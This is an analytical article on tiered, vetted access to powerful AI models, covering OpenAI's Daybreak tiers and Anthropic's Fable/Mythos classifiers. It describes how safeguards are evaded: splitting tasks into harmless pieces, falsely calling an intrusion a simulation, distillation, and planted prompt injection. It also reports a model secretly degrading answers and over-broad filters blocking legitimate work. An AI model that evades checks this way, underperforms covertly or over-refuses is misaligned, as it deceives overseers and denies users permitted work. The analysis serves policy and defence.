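# Selective access to powerful AI models: vetting users, monitoring them and deciding who is privileged

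## What selective access is and the security terms behind it

Selective access means giving users different AI models, or different abilities of one model, depending on who they are and what they plan to do. Developers of the most capable models use it mainly in cybersecurity and biology. They give the public a version that refuses certain work, and give a less restricted version to people who pass vetting, a check of their identity, affiliation and purpose. Each level of permission is called an access tier and has its own entry conditions, models and safeguards.

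A developer might limit access to selected users because the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. A software maintainer might paste in a few thousand lines of source code and type "find vulnerabilities in this code" in order to fix the flaws before a release. An attacker might make the same request about software that a target company runs, in order to break in. Neither has any reason to word the request differently, and the best answer for both is the same list of flaws. OpenAI gave nearly this example when it announced a pilot scheme for security workers in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and it admitted that restrictions meant to prevent harm had long got in the way of good-faith work. Work like finding vulnerabilities is usually called dual-use, meaning that it serves protection or research as well as attack, so the request alone does not show the intent.

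A developer that judges requests only by their wording must treat the two people alike. Checking who is asking lets it treat them differently, although a name and an employer don't reveal intent either. They do help the developer estimate risk, since a salaried analyst at a hospital is less likely to be an attacker than someone using an anonymous account opened an hour ago. They also give the developer someone to hold responsible. OpenAI still held approved users to its usage policies and trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials.

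### The vocabulary of access control

Computer security had terms for most aspects of selective access before large language models existed. Many of the standard definitions come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and they separate steps that people treat as one in everyday speech.

When a penetration tester, someone whom companies pay to break into their own systems, applies for a higher tier, the developer first has to establish that she is who she claims to be. NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity calls this step identity proofing and defines it as collecting, validating and verifying information about a person to gain assurance that the claimed identity is real. Authentication comes afterwards, at every login, when the tester proves that she possesses and controls her account's authenticators, such as a password or a hardware key. A correct password shows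 that somebody controls the account, but not that it is the tester, because she may have lent, sold or lost the password. Elsewhere, NIST defines authentication more broadly, as verifying the identity of "a user, process, or device", which covers software that logs in on a person's behalf.

Authorisation is the decision about what she may then do. NIST's *authorization* entry collects more than a dozen variants, most of which amount to a permission to use some resource of a system, or the act of granting one. NIST's *least privilege* entry defines the principle that a system should restrict users, and any processes acting for them, to the minimum that their assigned tasks require. On a strict reading, a tester whom a bank hires to probe its web application needs help with web applications but not with the control systems of a power station, and she needs no special access once the contract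 ends. Revocation is the withdrawal of access already granted. NIST's rule for privileged accounts, which G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* page reproduces, requires an organisation to monitor who holds privileged roles and to revoke access when a role is no longer appropriate.

The standard meaning of "privileged user" doesn't quite fit selective access. NIST's *privileged user* entry lists "root user" and "superuser" as synonyms, and its definition covers anyone whom an organisation has authorised, and "therefore" trusts, to carry out security tasks that are closed to everyone else. This describes an administrator, who creates accounts, changes settings or reads logs. An approved security researcher gets answers that other people do not get, but she does none of these administrative tasks and cannot change the model, its filters or anybody's permissions.

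Two related NIST definitions fit selective access better. Under NIST's *privilege* entry, a privilege can be a right of access to any "otherwise restricted object, state, or resource". The *privileged access account holder* entry lists special access to software applications as an example, and its definition requires extra training and a signed acceptable use policy. For selective access, a privileged user is anyone, inside or outside the developer, who can get from a model what the developer refuses its ordinary users. An employee who can switch the filters off is privileged in both senses.

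The "therefore" in NIST's wording means that trust follows from authorisation. Once an organisation has granted someone the privilege, it depends on that person's good conduct, whether or not she deserves the trust. Organisations vet users to try to make sure that they deserve it.

### Structured access

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, explains how a developer can share a model and still keep control of it. A trained model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that anyone who holds it can copy and inspect. It is also a tool that does useful work when a suitable computer runs it. Under structured access, the developer keeps the file and lets people use the model in certain ways, normally by sending requests to the developer's servers. Users never receive enough information to build an altered copy.

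Shevlane divided the necessary controls into two groups. The first, use controls, governs who may use the system and for what. Some use controls are built into the software, such as a second model that filters the main model's output. Others are procedural. A developer that does not want its language model to give medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data, or keep that text and vet its users, turning away anyone who plans to diagnose patients.

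Modification and reproduction controls exist to protect the use controls. A user who has the weights can retrain the model until a restriction is gone, or pass a copy to people who were never vetted. Even without the weights, a user can collect a model's answers and train a new model on them, which is one reason a provider might cap the number of queries. Vetting can therefore do little for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Shevlane listed partial remedies for software that runs on the user's own hardware, such as weights that work only with a secret key, or a network built so that any change to its weights ruins its performance, but he called that route "an uphill struggle".

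Shevlane argued that publishing only the safe part of the information does not work, because know-how has no "sweet spot" at which the recipient can achieve only the good ends. The recipient either knows too little to use the technology at all or knows enough to use it for anything. His example was DialoGPT, a chatbot from researchers at Microsoft, who worried that its replies were often offensive and so released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found substitute code online and got the chatbot's full output. Information also spreads from one recipient to the next, and the donor cannot take it back, but a developer that has kept the model can withdraw or narrow access if harm appears. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane's summary of the argument, connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects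 are already irreversible by the time they become apparent.

OpenAI tried both approaches. It released its GPT-2 language models in stages, starting with the smaller versions, which it believed were less open to misuse. From 2020, it kept their successor, GPT-3, on its own servers and gave approved users access through an interface.

One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the company that holds the model. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that open release spreads less power than its advocates suppose, because it lets each person use the tool but gives them no say over how anyone else uses it. The second reply seems right but does little to answer the objection. The first depends on an outside framework, and until somebody builds it, the developer decides alone. In 2022 Shevlane described structured access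 as being in its infancy.

### Admission, scope and observation

A selective access scheme has to decide who gets in, what they can obtain, and how they are monitored. These decisions correspond roughly to three much older services in computer security. In *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described authentication as determining who is responsible for a request, authorisation as determining whom to trust for a given purpose, and auditing as recording who did what and examining the record later. *architecting a secure system*, a set of course notes from the PDOS research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls the three "the gold standard" because each starts with Au, the chemical symbol for gold. According to the notes, auditing is needed because a system will often mistakenly allow requests that it should have blocked,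 and a record limits the damage.

A developer can set admission, scope and observation separately, and can tighten one to make up for loosening another. The public version of a model typically combines easy admission with a narrow scope. A developer might give a dozen well-known organisations a very wide scope, and then has to choose how closely to watch them. The three controls also fail separately. Admission fails when a thief takes over an approved account. Scope fails when a biologist's account also unlocks help with breaking into networks, even if the biologist was rightly admitted. Observation fails when nobody reads the logs, and it is of limited use when the developer cannot tell who is using an account.

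### Selective availability and the GPS precedent

Together, the controls should produce a security property called selective availability, in which the system stays available to some people while one of its capabilities stays closed to others. Both parts are necessary. A developer that switches a model off closes the dangerous capability to everyone, including defenders who would use it to protect software. A developer whose filters block its own approved defenders also fails, because it restricts the people the policy was meant to favour.

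The United States once gave selective access to the full accuracy of the Global Positioning System (GPS), which lets a receiver work out its position from precisely timed satellite signals. For national security reasons, the government deliberately degraded the public signal, chiefly by varying the clocks aboard the satellites. *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a report by a National Research Council expert committee, states that a civilian receiver was accurate to 100 metres, 95 per cent of the time. A military receiver with the right encryption keys could remove the added error and reach about 21 metres. Without the degradation, the public signal would have been accurate to around 30 metres, and recent measurements had come out at 5 to 10 metres.

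Civilians got round the deliberate errors in GPS signals by using differential GPS. A reference station at a precisely surveyed point compares the distances implied by the satellite signals with the true ones and broadcasts the difference, so that nearby receivers can subtract the error. This removes deliberate errors as well as natural ones. By 1995, according to the National Research Council, commercial and government differential systems were accurate to close to 1 metre in the United States and most populated parts of the world, far better than the 21 metres specified for the military. The Coast Guard and the Federal Aviation Administration were among the agencies planning such networks, so parts of the government were paying to remove errors that another part had added. Russia's GLONASS satellites, meanwhile, broadcast a signal without deliberate errors.

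The Defense Department reasonably argued that differential systems took skill and effort, that an enemy would more likely settle for the degraded public signal, and that American forces could jam or destroy local stations in a war. The committee answered that anyone able to operate GPS-guided weapons could also operate a differential station, which was cheap, took less than an hour to install and could transmit in bursts too short to detect easily. It added that 100 metres was already accurate enough to attack a city with chemical weapons. It concluded that continuing to deny accuracy in this way was "a strategy that ultimately will fail", and recommended turning the degradation off at once and jamming signals inside a war zone instead. It did want to keep the separate encrypted military code for authorised users, because forces that had it could jam the public signal without losing their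 own.

Giving authorised users reliable access was also difficult. The National Research Council recorded that American forces at times had so few authorised GPS receivers that the government changed the accuracy setting, later restoring it to 100 metres. The Council described distributing the keys by hand as "laborious and time consuming".

In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) announced that the policy would end at midnight on 1 May. He cited threat assessments which found that stopping would have minimal effect on national security, and said the government had demonstrated that it could deny signals region by region. The old method could degrade the signal only worldwide, according to the government's page on *Selective Availability*. Civilian accuracy was expected to improve from within 100 metres to within 20, according to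 another official page, *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature.

The precedent suggests that a restriction is about as useful as it is hard to get around. A serious military opponent could by then get around the GPS restriction with little trouble, while surveyors and transport agencies were still burdened by it. In AI, the closest thing to GLONASS is a rival model of similar ability, especially an open-weight one. When OpenAI launched its pilot, it expected many cyber-capable models from different providers, including open-weight ones. Differential GPS corresponds to any method of rebuilding the withheld ability from the public version, such as splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions.

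GPS satellites broadcast to everyone and receive nothing back from the receivers, so access depended only on having a key, and the signal gave no way to observe users. A provider that runs a model on its own servers is much better placed in this respect, because it handles every request and can close one account while leaving the others open.

### How a model differs from a protected file

Ordinary access control was developed for stored information rather than AI models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, discusses how to protect "computer-stored information" from unauthorised use or modification. A payroll file, for example, has a name and a location, and the system keeps a list of who may open it. When someone tries to open the file, the system checks the list and refuses anyone who is not on it.

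A model uses the same weights to find a flaw in a program as it does to read, explain and repair the program, so a developer can't lock its ability to find vulnerabilities separately, as it could lock a file. GPT-2 is a crude example of this problem. OpenAI held back the larger versions because they might be misused, but the smaller ones were weaker at everything, and Shevlane called model size "a very imprecise method" of controlling use.

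Developers therefore enforce much of the limit on access by controlling how the model responds. They rely on trained refusal, a model's learned tendency to decline certain requests, and on classifier safeguards, separate systems that screen requests or answers and can block or reroute them. Both estimate what a piece of text is for, so both sometimes block legitimate work and allow misuse. Authorisation for the payroll file is a lookup with a definite result, but for a model it becomes an estimate that can be wrong. Least privilege becomes approximate as well. A developer can give an approved tester reduced refusals, a setting with fewer blocks on dual-use work, but has trouble making that setting permit only the work her contract covers.

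The next difficulty is intent, because an approved user of a dual-use model can make a harmful request in the same words as a legitimate one. A file system can't tell a dishonest payroll clerk from an honest one either, but the main danger there is that the wrong person reads the file, so verifying identity removes most of the risk. Suppose the tester has a client's permission to attack a server this week but loses it by the next. Her name, employer and prompts stay the same, and only the server's owner, with whom the developer has no dealings, can say whether the work is still allowed. OpenAI forbids "unauthorized testing" even to its approved users, but their requests may not show whether the testing is authorised.

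Finally, revoking a user's access stops further requests, but the user keeps every answer already received. Shevlane's point that the donor of published information cannot take it back, and that the recipient can pass it on, also applies to a model's answers. Structured access controls the use of the model but not what happens to its output. The owner of a copied payroll file has the same problem but knows what the file contained. A model composes a new answer each time, so after a misuse the developer can find out what the user obtained only if it kept a record. How much this matters depends on the field. A leaked software flaw loses most of its value once the maintainer has fixed it and users have installed the fix, whereas a method for making a dangerous pathogen stays useful for as long as somebody has a copy.

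## Choosing which capabilities to restrict and how to separate them

Before a developer decides who may use a restricted ability, it must decide whether the model is capable enough to need restricting. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules that grade each model by the severe harm it could help to cause. In cybersecurity, the grades that matter are High and Critical. OpenAI warned in December 2025 that a model at High could eventually assist with complex intrusions or with developing zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on flaws that the software's maintainers don't yet know about, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text, had risen from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August to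 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI was already planning to block or reroute unsafe requests and to set up a trusted access programme.

A Critical model no longer needs a skilled person to guide it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classes a model as Critical if it can either find flaws and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

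OpenAI decided in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra met this definition. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. It therefore tested Astra on 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra managed to run its own code far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In tests led by human experts, it also built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

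The two grades have led to different amounts of restriction. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. The following month, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described the first general-purpose model with safeguards for that grade. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that by July the company was treating all three models in a new family as High, including the cheapest, and had matched each model's safeguards to its capabilities. OpenAI released all of these High models widely. For Astra, it delayed parts of the development and the release, strengthened its safeguards, and at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

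One weakness of using thresholds to trigger restrictions is that the developer that wants to sell the model also defines them and judges the evidence. A model's grade at release may also understate what it can do six months later. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that safeguards "cannot wait for a single future threshold", because people were getting stronger results from existing models by surrounding them with better software and giving them more computing time.

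Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explained its restrictions in terms of uplift, meaning help towards serious harm that an attacker could not have got elsewhere, for instance from a search engine. It had long blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but in June 2026 it used this reasoning to restrict most requests about biology and chemistry until it could separate dangerous requests from harmless ones more precisely. It had tested its newest models on predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. They outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus, so Anthropic was no longer certain that the narrow block was enough.

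After choosing which capability to restrict, a developer has to separate it from everything else the model can do. Developers have used four methods, often in combination: withholding the model, placing classifiers in front of it, training a more permissive variant, and reducing refusals for particular requests.

### Withholding the whole model

In April 2026 Anthropic kept an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and gave it only to selected cyber defenders and makers of critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The group had about 50 members until Anthropic expanded it to roughly 200 in June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

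This method works even when the developer has no reliable safeguards, because outsiders cannot send the model requests that might get around its filters. It suits a developer that has just discovered a dangerous ability. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that Anthropic had judged at the time that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

Restricting a whole model denies everyone else, including most defenders, its harmless abilities along with the dangerous ones. Chris Boehm, a field chief technology officer at the security company Zero Networks, told Help Net Security that when only 200 organisations have a capability, "it barely moves the needle for the industry". He is clearly right about a company's private code, which no Glasswing member will check. The argument is weaker for software that many people share. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser,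 worked with Anthropic throughout 2026 to find flaws using successive Claude models, a Mozilla engineer said in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Everyone who updates Firefox benefits from those repairs without access to the model.

### Placing classifiers in front of shared weights

Less than three months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class in two versions that share the same underlying model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the existing Glasswing partners. Anthropic added classifiers to Fable that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as signs of distillation, which is training another model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers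 instead, and the user gets a notice.

Mythos 5 is the same model with some classifiers lifted, and Anthropic can lift them separately, so one set of weights can serve several access tiers. Glasswing partners got a version without the cybersecurity classifiers. For biologists, Anthropic planned a version that lifts the biology and chemistry classifiers but keeps the cybersecurity ones, so a biologist's access need not include help with breaking into networks.

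The main advantage is that the public can still use nearly all of the model's capabilities. The classifiers triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and Anthropic described Fable's performance in the rest as effectively the same as Mythos's. A later comparison supports this for ordinary scientific work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6 per cent for the public version and 75.3 per cent for the restricted one on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research tasks, and attributes the gap to tasks on which the safeguards intervened. In cybersecurity tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress when there was no attempt to evade them.

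The average of 5 per cent is low partly because most people never ask about viruses or software flaws. When a biologist used Fable 5 in June, the older model answered most of her professional questions. Anthropic openly accepted this, writing that it wanted to release the model soon "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Its head of product management told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch.

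Classifiers are separate systems, so the developer can narrow them later without retraining the main model. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 would bring 85 per cent fewer interventions on medical or biology questions. Help Net Security reported that in early testing of Fable 5.2 in November, Anthropic recorded a further 40 per cent fewer biology blocks and 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity blocks. If the two biology figures measured the same thing, about 9 per cent of the original interventions would remain. Anthropic maintains that the 5.2 safeguards are as robust as those of 5.1. If they are also as robust as the safeguards in June, most of the original biology blocks were unnecessary.

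A classifier also has to cover every model that has the ability. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent of the known flaws in an Anthropic test called CVE Rediscovery, compared with 81.3 per cent for the cheaper Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) highlights a footnote stating that the two performed about equally in cybersecurity on Anthropic's other evaluations. Restricting Mythos alone would have achieved little, and Anthropic also makes security teams apply for advanced cyber abilities on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

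The weakness of shared weights is that the public product contains the full restricted ability. Anyone who gets a request past the classifiers reaches the model that Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations, which nobody could do with Mythos Preview. For code scanning, Anthropic partly avoids the choice by letting enterprise customers outside its verification programme use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and tracks whether they get fixed. These customers get much of the defensive benefit, presumably with less freedom to use the model for other tasks.

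### Training a more permissive variant

Lifting the classifiers leaves trained refusals in place, because those are part of the model's weights. OpenAI has therefore trained separate versions of its models for approved security workers. The first, GPT-5.4-Cyber, appeared in April 2026. OpenAI described it as less likely to refuse legitimate security work. It also had new abilities, such as analysing a compiled program for malware without the source code. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. GPT-5.6-Cyber came out in August, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the latest variant in November.

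A developer that releases separate versions can train the public model to refuse more and the restricted one to refuse less. It can also make the restricted model more skilled. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 per cent on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a remote target. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Cyber outperformed Astra, the model from which it was derived, on most cybersecurity tasks, even those that Astra attempted without refusing.

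A permissive variant, however, will refuse fewer of a thief's requests if the thief takes over an approved account. OpenAI wrote in April that models trained to be more permissive need more restrictive deployment. Each variant also needs its own assessment, since the extra training might push it over a threshold that the parent model did not reach. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6-Cyber separately and placed it at High, like its parent. It classifies GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. Variants also become outdated quickly. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI was already offering GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model than the one underlying GPT-6 Cyber.

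Developers can also limit an ability during training, but this affects every user. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic, while training the 5.2 models, limited their gains in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as designing new language model architectures. Anthropic kept these skills at roughly the level of Opus 5.5 and claims that related skills, such as general coding, did not suffer. Because Fable and Mythos share their weights, vetted organisations do not get the stronger skills either. This approach does not depend on classifiers or vetting, but it limits the model for everyone, so it is not selective access.

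Anthropic had earlier tried to restrict the same kind of work secretly. According to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, Fable 5 launched with a hidden measure that made the model less useful when it detected someone trying to build a competing frontier AI, without notifying the user or switching to a fallback model. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies", and later added that Anthropic had backed down after an outcry from researchers. Secrecy gives an adversary less information, but it also prevents a legitimate user from telling a restricted answer from a bad one. A user who doesn't know that a restriction exists has no reason to complain or apply for a higher tier.

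### Switching reduced refusals on for each request

Much of an approved security engineer's work needs no special permission. OpenAI's current system lets her keep the standard safeguards for that work and ask for reduced refusals only when she needs them. The system is part of Daybreak, which is what OpenAI now calls its cybersecurity products and the trusted access scheme it began in February.

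According to OpenAI's help page for Daybreak, the safeguards change only after three steps. OpenAI first approves the organisation. An administrator at the organisation then enables Daybreak for particular employees or projects. Finally, the employee switches it on for a request, either with a toggle in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, or with a setting in the request that her software sends. The toggle is off by default. Choosing a tier does not choose the model, so an engineer who selects Daybreak Red, the higher of the two tiers, still gets the model she named.

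This comes closer to least privilege than a permanently unlocked account does. If the engineer asks an AI agent to tidy up a website and the agent finds instructions an attacker planted in a file, its ordinary safeguards are still in place. If OpenAI records each use of the switch, reviewers can also see later when the engineer claimed to need more access.

The switch protects much less against bad faith, because a dishonest employee or a thief who controls her account can turn it on. It also can't separate capabilities by itself, since it only controls when a change in the classifiers or the model's behaviour takes effect. Its complexity causes errors too, so OpenAI has to tell customers who still see cyber safety messages after approval to check which workspace, model and product they are using.

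### What each Daybreak tier opens

OpenAI divides users into three groups. Standard covers anyone who lacks approval or has Daybreak switched off. Daybreak Blue is the starting point for most defenders. Daybreak Red is for organisations that test systems by attacking them, and individuals cannot currently apply for it. The table follows OpenAI's help page as of the end of November 2026.

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
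|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Threat modelling, secure code review and patching, general defence | Sorting reported flaws, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Advanced authorised security tests and controlled vulnerability research |
| Earlier mainline models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol; GPT-6 Luna; GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
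| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, for customers who already had access |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
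| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with a separate approval |

The Blue tier gives users less on newer models. In August it lifted classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was then OpenAI's flagship model on general release, but it changes nothing on the GPT-6.2 models. When OpenAI announced Astra's Critical grade in September, it said that access for advanced defensive work would expand through Blue after the first testers. Nearly three months later, Blue users could get that access only inside an organisation that also had Red. OpenAI has kept the tier's name but moved the strongest models out of its reach, so "approved for Blue" does not describe a fixed set of abilities.

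The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The size of the disadvantage depends on how far open-weight models trail the restricted ones. Blue users still have the better tool for the tasks it allows if the gap is large, but if it is small, the restriction mainly burdens the people who applied for permission, much as the degraded GPS signal came to burden surveyors.

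OpenAI can also reduce an account's access. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said that the model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests than usual for accounts it considers higher risk. In effect, OpenAI assigns these accounts to a level below Standard.

### The completion test of August 2026

When OpenAI launched the Blue and Red tiers, it measured how much they changed the model's behaviour. Its internal test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, recorded how often each model completed requests involving advanced security work, such as getting round a login check, gaining higher privileges on a computer or linking several exploits into a chain (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

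| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes the classifiers that screen cybersecurity requests to Sol, but this raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point because the model's trained refusals stopped nearly everything the classifiers would have stopped. On these requests, removing one safeguard makes almost no difference while the other remains.

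Blue can still be useful for the work it is meant for, such as analysing malware or checking a patch, where Sol may be willing to help but an oversensitive classifier blocks it. OpenAI built the test from advanced and sensitive requests instead. The half point also doesn't suggest that the classifiers are unnecessary for the public. They matter most when somebody has found a wording that overcomes the trained refusals, and OpenAI did not design this test to measure that.

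The larger changes came from training. GPT-5.5-Cyber still failed to complete 42.7 per cent of the requests, and security researchers had complained about its persistent refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber failed on 5 per cent. In one example, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied when OpenAI asked for a Mac program that would bypass the system's password store and decrypt Chrome's cookies. Thieves want cookies because they can keep a person logged in to websites, and a company that hires a penetration tester may want to know whether cookies could be stolen from its staff's laptops. The request closely resembles credential theft, which OpenAI had given in February as an example of plainly malicious activity.

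The test measures whether the model completes a request, not whether its answer would work. It also can't show whether the permissive model still refuses what it should, because a model that completed every request would score 100 per cent. Measuring that would require a second set of requests that are improper even for an approved tester, and the ideal model would complete none of them.

OpenAI's other results from August show how far willingness and skill can come apart. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on ExploitGym, and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. It did worse on two other benchmarks:

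- In the Vulnerability Discovery and Report Writing evaluation, an agent searches a body of code that contains a known flaw, and earns points for finding serious flaws, demonstrating them and reporting them well. Sol scored higher. OpenAI believes that the permissive model lost points because it sometimes wrote shorter and less detailed reports.
- ExploitBench requires a full exploit for a flaw in V8, with more of the browser's protections left on and less information than ExploitGym provides. Sol with Blue did best within the standard limit of 300 turns, and used fewer tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. The gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns.

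With the same Blue access, Sol completed 2 per cent of the advanced requests in the completion test but was the best exploit writer in ExploitBench. It evidently has the skill and doesn't refuse every task that calls for it. Its refusals most likely depend on how someone presents the work, so that it responds differently to a benchmark task than to a bare request for an attack tool. If so, training a model to refuse blocks certain kinds of request more than it blocks an ability.

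### How separation fails

Classifiers and trained refusals miss some harmful requests and block some legitimate ones, and users notice when legitimate work is blocked. Soon after Fable 5 appeared, people were sharing examples of its filters in action. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the filters "quite sensitive" and potentially frustrating, but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that by August many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the most capable models. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended and might stop work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity, including long-running agent tasks.

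Even a good classifier will block many honest people if attackers are rare. Suppose one security request in a thousand is malicious, and the classifier catches 95 per cent of the malicious requests while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of the others. Out of 100,000 requests, it would correctly block 95 and wrongly block 1,998, or about 21 honest requests for each malicious one. A stricter classifier would catch a few of the 5 malicious requests this one missed, but it would also block more honest ones. Vetting reduces the number of wrongly blocked requests by exempting many honest specialists from the classifier. Falling back to an older model makes each error less disruptive, because the user gets a weaker answer rather than none.

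The opposite error, allowing harmful use, is harder to see. A person can obtain a restricted result by asking for pieces that each have an ordinary use and putting them together elsewhere. A classifier that judges one request at a time may assess every piece correctly and still miss the harmful purpose of the combination. The person can also spread the pieces over several conversations, accounts or companies, and use an open-weight model for any step that a restricted model would refuse.

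Lying about the context can have a similar effect. In August 2026, according to Mediasat, hackers used the AI agent in Cursor, a coding tool, to attack seven companies. They got its help by falsely telling it that the intrusion was a simulation. An honest tester might describe a real simulation the same way, and the agent had no reliable way to check whether the claim was true.

Developers have responded by judging requests together. Anthropic said it keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days partly because some attacks operate across many requests, and Help Net Security reports that the safeguards on the 5.2 models look for patterns of misuse over multiple requests. OpenAI widened the context that its monitoring systems consider for high-risk users of Astra. Examining more requests gives a developer more evidence of a user's purpose, but the developer must keep or at least process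 more of what its customers write. It also misses requests that the same person sends to another company's model.

Distillation works in a similar way on a much larger scale. A competitor collects answers, each of which the developer was willing to give, and trains its own model on them. That model may have much of the original's ability but none of its classifiers. Anthropic describes the practice as industrial in scale, and reported that the techniques it now uses in Fable 5.2 had cut the amount of data distillers collected by 90 to 99 per cent. Whether the remaining data is enough to reproduce a restricted ability depends on which answers it contains, which those percentages don't measure.

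## Deciding who counts as a privileged user

Developers choose who gets greater access to a model based partly on risk: how likely the applicant is to misuse the model, how likely a thief is to take over their access, and how much damage would follow. They also consider how much good the applicant could do. Calling a user "trusted" conflates risk and benefit. A water company that serves ten million people would benefit a lot from finding its own software flaws before an attacker does, but its importance doesn't make its employees more honest or its passwords harder to steal.

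### Which grounds bear on risk

A job in security or biology is the most obvious reason to admit someone, but past conduct is better evidence because it is specific to the person rather than the group she belongs to. Someone who has found a serious flaw and reported it privately to people who could fix it has already handled dangerous information responsibly. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* used track record when it offered $10 million in credits to teams that had already found and fixed flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. This criterion puts newcomers at a disadvantage because they have no record to show.

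Accountability can reduce risk even if the developer learns nothing about a user's character. If the user has agreed to the developer's terms, and the developer knows who she is and could report her to the police, she could lose her career for misusing the model. That deters most professionals, but it does little to deter an attacker whose own government is behind the attack.

Requiring applicants to need the restricted ability lowers the total risk, even though the need doesn't make any applicant safer, because every unnecessary account is one more that a thief could take over. Approved users in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) meet fewer cybersecurity blocks on Claude. Anthropic tells customers that everyday work such as reviewing code requires no approval, and it asks applicants for the highest tier to list what they cannot do in the tier below.

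The public benefit of giving a user access is a reason to accept the risk, but it doesn't reduce the risk. Users who offer more benefit may even carry more risk, since a company whose software is widely used attracts more skilled thieves.

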